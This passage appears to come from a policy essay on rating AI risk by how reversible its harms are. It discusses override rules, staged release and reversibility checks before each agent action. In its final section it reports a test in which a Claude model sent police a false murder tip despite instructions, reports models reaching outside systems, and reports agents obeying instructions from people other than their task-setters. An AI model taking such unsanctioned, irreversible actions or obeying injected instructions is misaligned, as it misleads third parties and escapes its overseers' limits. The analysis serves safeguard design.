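- Each extra unit of review or rollback removes a constant share of the recoverable harm that remains.
- Only prevention reduces the irreversible part, and every irreversible event costs at least a set amount.
- The company judges risk by its average loss in the worst sessions, across a limited set of attack scenarios.

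The proof depends mostly on the third assumption, that review can't stop an irreversible transfer. If that is true, it follows almost immediately that more review won't help. But an employee who has to approve a transfer before it leaves the bank can stop it, a limit Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. If review blocked 90% of the transfers, the minimum average loss would fall to about $2,970, still above the company's limit. At 92% it would fall to about $2,380, and the proof would no longer show that prevention is necessary.

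All the figures are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how much prevention a real bank needs. The argument is more useful for showing that a safeguard against irreversible harm has to work before the action takes effect. A regulator can't require this without first identifying which harms are irreversible.

### A separate axis

An AI rule could have assessors rate recoverability on a separate axis, alongside probability and severity. It could adapt its wording from *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents that rates reversibility separately from a harm's intensity and scale. That rating covers both whether someone can restore the data and whether anyone can undo the real-world consequences.

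The best evidence would be records of how often people recovered from similar harms, and how long it took. Nagaraj and Lee calculate recoverability as the chance of detecting a harm in time, multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. Suppose a welfare office detects 90% of wrongly delayed payments within a month, and half the families in those cases recover fully once paid. Recoverability is then only 45%, even though a caseworker can correct every record. Attacks can also lower recoverability. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, it drops from 85% to 25% because attackers hide their tracks and act faster than staff can repair the damage.

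If the developer bears the burden of proof, an answer of "unknown" counts as "irreversible". Canada's questionnaire instead gives unknown answers the lowest score. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses the stricter default for AI agents, so any action its software doesn't recognise counts as irreversible.

Their work also shows how much ratings can vary. They drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then re-rated 148 of them with help from an AI model. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were less favourable. The differences arose partly over whether to count outsiders who might have seen a change, and over who could reverse it. One reviewer can't show which ratings are right, but a regulator would need to settle both questions before companies started rating their own products.

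A developer could make a harm look more recoverable than it is by choosing which category to put it in. Khan and Prithula rank eleven categories of harm by how irreversible they tend to be, with environmental harm first and financial or occupational harm last. Using such a ranking, a developer could classify an eviction as a financial loss, and therefore as recoverable. The assessor should rate what happens to the people affected, whatever the category.

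The rule must also specify how to use the recoverability rating. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) judges reversibility, the reach of an action and the access it gives to others separately, but combines them into one severity level. Someone who sees only that level may not know whether the harm was permanent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, scores irreversibility before the insurer considers anything else, such as how far the damage could spread. Reading data scores 0, sending an email 0.8 and permanent deletion 1.

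Other recent schemes don't rate reversibility separately. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) includes it in three severity weights for biased AI systems, and Chin's seven dimensions of catastrophic risk don't include it.

If an assessor multiplies a recoverability score by the harm's probability, permanence again counts least for the rarest harms. A rule can avoid this by raising a system's tier by a fixed amount, such as one level, for any irreversible harm, however unlikely the harm is.

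### An override rule

Under an override rule, a system goes in the top tier if it could cause serious irreversible harm, whatever its other ratings. On a plain reading, the EU's current rule for medical software works this way. The assessor needs evidence of what an error could do, but does not have to estimate how often errors happen. For the medical tool, the assessor only needs to know that an overdose of the drug can destroy hearing and that staff may follow the tool's recommendations.

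Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose something similar for certifying agents at banks. An agent that fails one essential safety test can't get a certificate, even if its average performance is high.

Developers could get around an override rule in several ways. A company might describe its dosing tool as a reference work and say that the doctor makes every decision. It might also split the tool into two products, one to estimate how fast a patient clears the drug and one to turn that estimate into a dose, and argue that neither can hurt anyone on its own. A regulator could respond by classifying tools according to how hospitals actually use them.

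To compare an override rule with a separate axis, suppose a scheme has three tiers. The assessor rates probability and severity from 1 to 3 each and multiplies them. A product of 1 or 2 falls in the low tier, 3 or 4 in the middle tier, and 6 or 9 in the high tier. Severity covers how bad the harm is at first, but not how long it lasts. With the separate axis, an irreversible harm raises the tier by one level.

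| System | Probability × severity | Recoverability | Original tier | With a separate axis | With an override rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits tool | 3 × 1 = 3 | Recoverable if appeals are quick | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Medical tool | 1 × 2 = 2 | Irreversible | Low | **Middle** | **High** |
| General-purpose model | 1 × 3 = 3 | Irreversible | Middle | **High** | **High** |

The medical tool was originally in a lower tier than the benefits tool, and the general-purpose model was in the same tier as the benefits tool. Both designs move the medical tool and the general-purpose model up. The override moves the medical tool further, because the low probability of injury still lowers the tool's tier under the separate axis but not under the override.

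If one family in 10,000 loses its home before the office corrects a mistake, an assessor who applies the override literally would have to move the benefits tool into the top tier too.

### Can an override rule ignore probability?

The main objection to an override rule is that, without a minimum probability, any conceivable catastrophe can put a system in the top tier. For example, a spam filter might hide an email about a gas leak, and people might die. If that possibility is enough, spam filters and nearly everything else belong in the top tier, and inspectors can no longer use it to decide where to look first. Useful products would also reach people later.

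Setting a minimum probability is the simplest reply, but it would let whoever estimates the probability control the tier, which is the weakness the override was meant to remove. A per-use minimum would also ignore how often a system is used. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000 per use, the medical tool would be exempt from the override however many hospitals used it. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, review reduces irreversible catastrophes to about 0.066% of sessions. That is within a limit of 0.1%, but at a million sessions a year it still means about 660 catastrophes.

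Their test of whether prevention is necessary also includes a probability. With the $2,500 limit, an irreversible event expected once in 100,000 sessions would trigger the test only if it cost more than $2.5 million. The test therefore excludes far-fetched disasters, but it can also exclude rare ones that could realistically happen.

A plausibility test doesn't require a numerical probability. The regulator would have to describe how the system could lead to the harm and give evidence for each step, such as a past accident, an experiment or established science. The medical tool would clearly meet this test. The spam filter would not if gas companies also warn people by phone and siren, because everyone would still be warned if the filter hid the email.

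This gives up some protection against harms without precedent, because there may be a step that nobody has demonstrated. It can also include very unlikely harms. If a route has ten steps and each has a 10% chance of following from the one before, every step is plausible, but the chance of the whole route is 1 in 10 billion. Developers would also have a reason to avoid experiments that might demonstrate a missing step. A regulator could discourage this by treating a step as plausible if the developer could have tested it and chose not to.

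Lawmakers could instead name the harms that trigger the override, such as death, permanent disability and the release of a dangerous pathogen. Companies would know in advance what to look for, and opponents of a product couldn't invent a new type of catastrophe to stop it. But the list would miss harms that lawmakers hadn't thought of, such as a permanent seizure of power. Lawmakers would also still have to decide how closely a system must be connected to the harm, since even a spam filter can contribute to a death.

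A cost limit would leave the system in the top tier but cap what the developer has to spend on safeguards. If the cap depends on the size of the risk, someone has to estimate the probability again. Setting the cap at a fixed share of the product's revenue, such as 2%, avoids that, but patients using a bestselling tool would get better protection than patients using an identical tool that sells badly.

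The plausibility test probably has the least serious drawbacks for AI, because laboratories can often test the steps towards a harm even when nobody knows how often the harm will occur. A list of named harms could support the test by specifying which harms are serious enough to qualify. Mistakes would also do less damage if the top tier required stronger safeguards and evidence instead of banning the product.

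### No single point of failure

An AI rule could extend aviation's single-failure rule to permanent harm. The assessor would list what could go wrong, such as a wrong output, a stolen password or a skipped check, and work out whether any of these could cause permanent harm on its own.

If hospital staff usually follow the medical tool, one wrong recommendation could deafen a patient. The developer could add a simple program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum for the patient's weight. Engineers could test this safeguard without knowing how often the tool makes such mistakes, by feeding dangerous doses into the system and checking whether the program stops them.

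Proving that safeguards fail independently is harder. Suppose the tool recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 uses, and a second AI model that checks its work misses 1% of dangerous doses. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous dose gets through once in a million uses. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first and misses 60% of these doses, one gets through about every 17,000 uses. The fixed maximum is less likely to share the tool's errors, but both would fail if a nurse entered the wrong weight.

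Hsu and colleagues recommend testing all the safeguards around an agent together, because different safeguards catch different failures and none is sufficient alone. They list 55 possible controls, including limits on what an agent can access, human approval, and systems that reverse its changes.

A developer could get around this rule by presenting a model and a slightly retrained copy as two separate safeguards, or by counting a doctor who approves everything as the second safeguard. It could also avoid the rule entirely by calling the injury reversible.

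The rule is especially hard to meet for a general-purpose model that anyone can download. A user may be able to remove all of the model's built-in safeguards at once, and the developer doesn't control the remaining protection, such as screening by companies that sell DNA.

### Staged release and withdrawal

A developer that can't rule out irreversible harm can at least limit how many people a mistake reaches by releasing the system in stages. It starts with a small group of users and expands only after showing that it can still withdraw the system. Staged release has quasi-option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more about the risks.

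The assessor needs to know what would trigger a withdrawal, how long it would take, and what would be left afterwards. A written plan is weak evidence of this, so the maker of the medical tool could agree with a hospital to switch the tool off on an unannounced day, time how long the last computer takes to stop using it, and check that pharmacists can still work out doses themselves. The maker should repeat the test after major changes. Hsu and colleagues similarly let a new model, new tools or weaker safeguards invalidate an earlier assessment.

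A small stage is unlikely to reveal a rare harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury from the medical tool in the first year, its developer would need about 150 hospitals, and should then expect three patients to lose their hearing. So a small first stage without injuries gives the developer little reason to expand. The developer would learn more by checking how often the tool recommends a dangerous dose that a pharmacist then corrects, because these near misses are likely to be more common than injuries.

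A developer could choose healthy patients for the first stage, expand on fixed dates regardless of what it learns, or practise withdrawal only on test computers. A regulator could prevent much of this by choosing some of the first users and setting a minimum number of uses before each expansion.

### A check before each action

A model's risk tier doesn't determine whether people can undo what it does. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test on 18 July 2026 in which Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model sent the police a false tip that it might have seen someone matching the description in the area.

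Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The police didn't pass the tip on to investigators because a filter had marked it as spam. Anthropic found the tip in its logs only on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

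Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a tier based on dangerous capabilities would have been a poor guide to this risk. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of the company's most powerful models, including Mythos 5, also gained access to outside systems during tests. Clicking "submit" would have done no harm on a practice page, but on the police site it put a false statement into records that Anthropic didn't control. If detectives had questioned someone because of the tip, deleting it later wouldn't have undone the questioning.

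Nagaraj and Lee would assign a risk tier to each agent, even when several run on the same model. The tier would depend on how long the agent acts without review, whether people can reverse its actions, and how far damage could spread.

A check before each action goes further. When an agent proposes a step, a separate program rates how reversible it is, and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to approve it. Waghmare and Sufi count a step as fully restorable only if it meets three conditions:

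- Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

They treat a message to an outsider as irreversible even if someone can delete it later. The false tip would therefore have needed approval, provided the program detected that clicking the button would send a message. *POLAR* (2026) instead describes a program that searches for a series of actions that would undo the proposed step. Any step with effects outside the system scores zero.

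Agents can't be relied on to distinguish recoverable actions from unrecoverable ones themselves. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models and found that agents often followed instructions from someone who hadn't set the task. They did so in about 46% of runs when the action was reversible and about 45% when it involved sending money or login details.

The company running the agent should have to prove that an undo command works. Waghmare and Sufi tested several. Restoring an earlier version of a file after a colleague had edited it erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. Whether unsaved text in a closed browser tab came back depended on the browser and the type of text box.

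Companies could game the check by labelling risky tools as safe. For 118 of 481 tools, the labels that came with them implied a different rating from Waghmare and Sufi's draft, and 20 of those tools would have avoided an approval that the draft required. A company could also divide a task among several agents. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. They recommend assessing the agents as a single system.

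Frequent requests for approval can also weaken the check. Waghmare and Sufi found that their method would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per task in records of 1,209 harmless tasks. It would also have flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify that action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule. But all 11 additional detections depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak.

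People who see many approval requests may start approving them without reading. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent as more autonomous if its records showed this happening, regardless of the company's policy. They also suggest occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal to see whether reviewers catch it.

Even a careful reviewer can't stop an irreversible step that a person takes outside the system. If the general-purpose model explains how to make a pathogen, its only action is to send text to the user. To prevent the harm, the check would have to treat sending that answer as the irreversible step.
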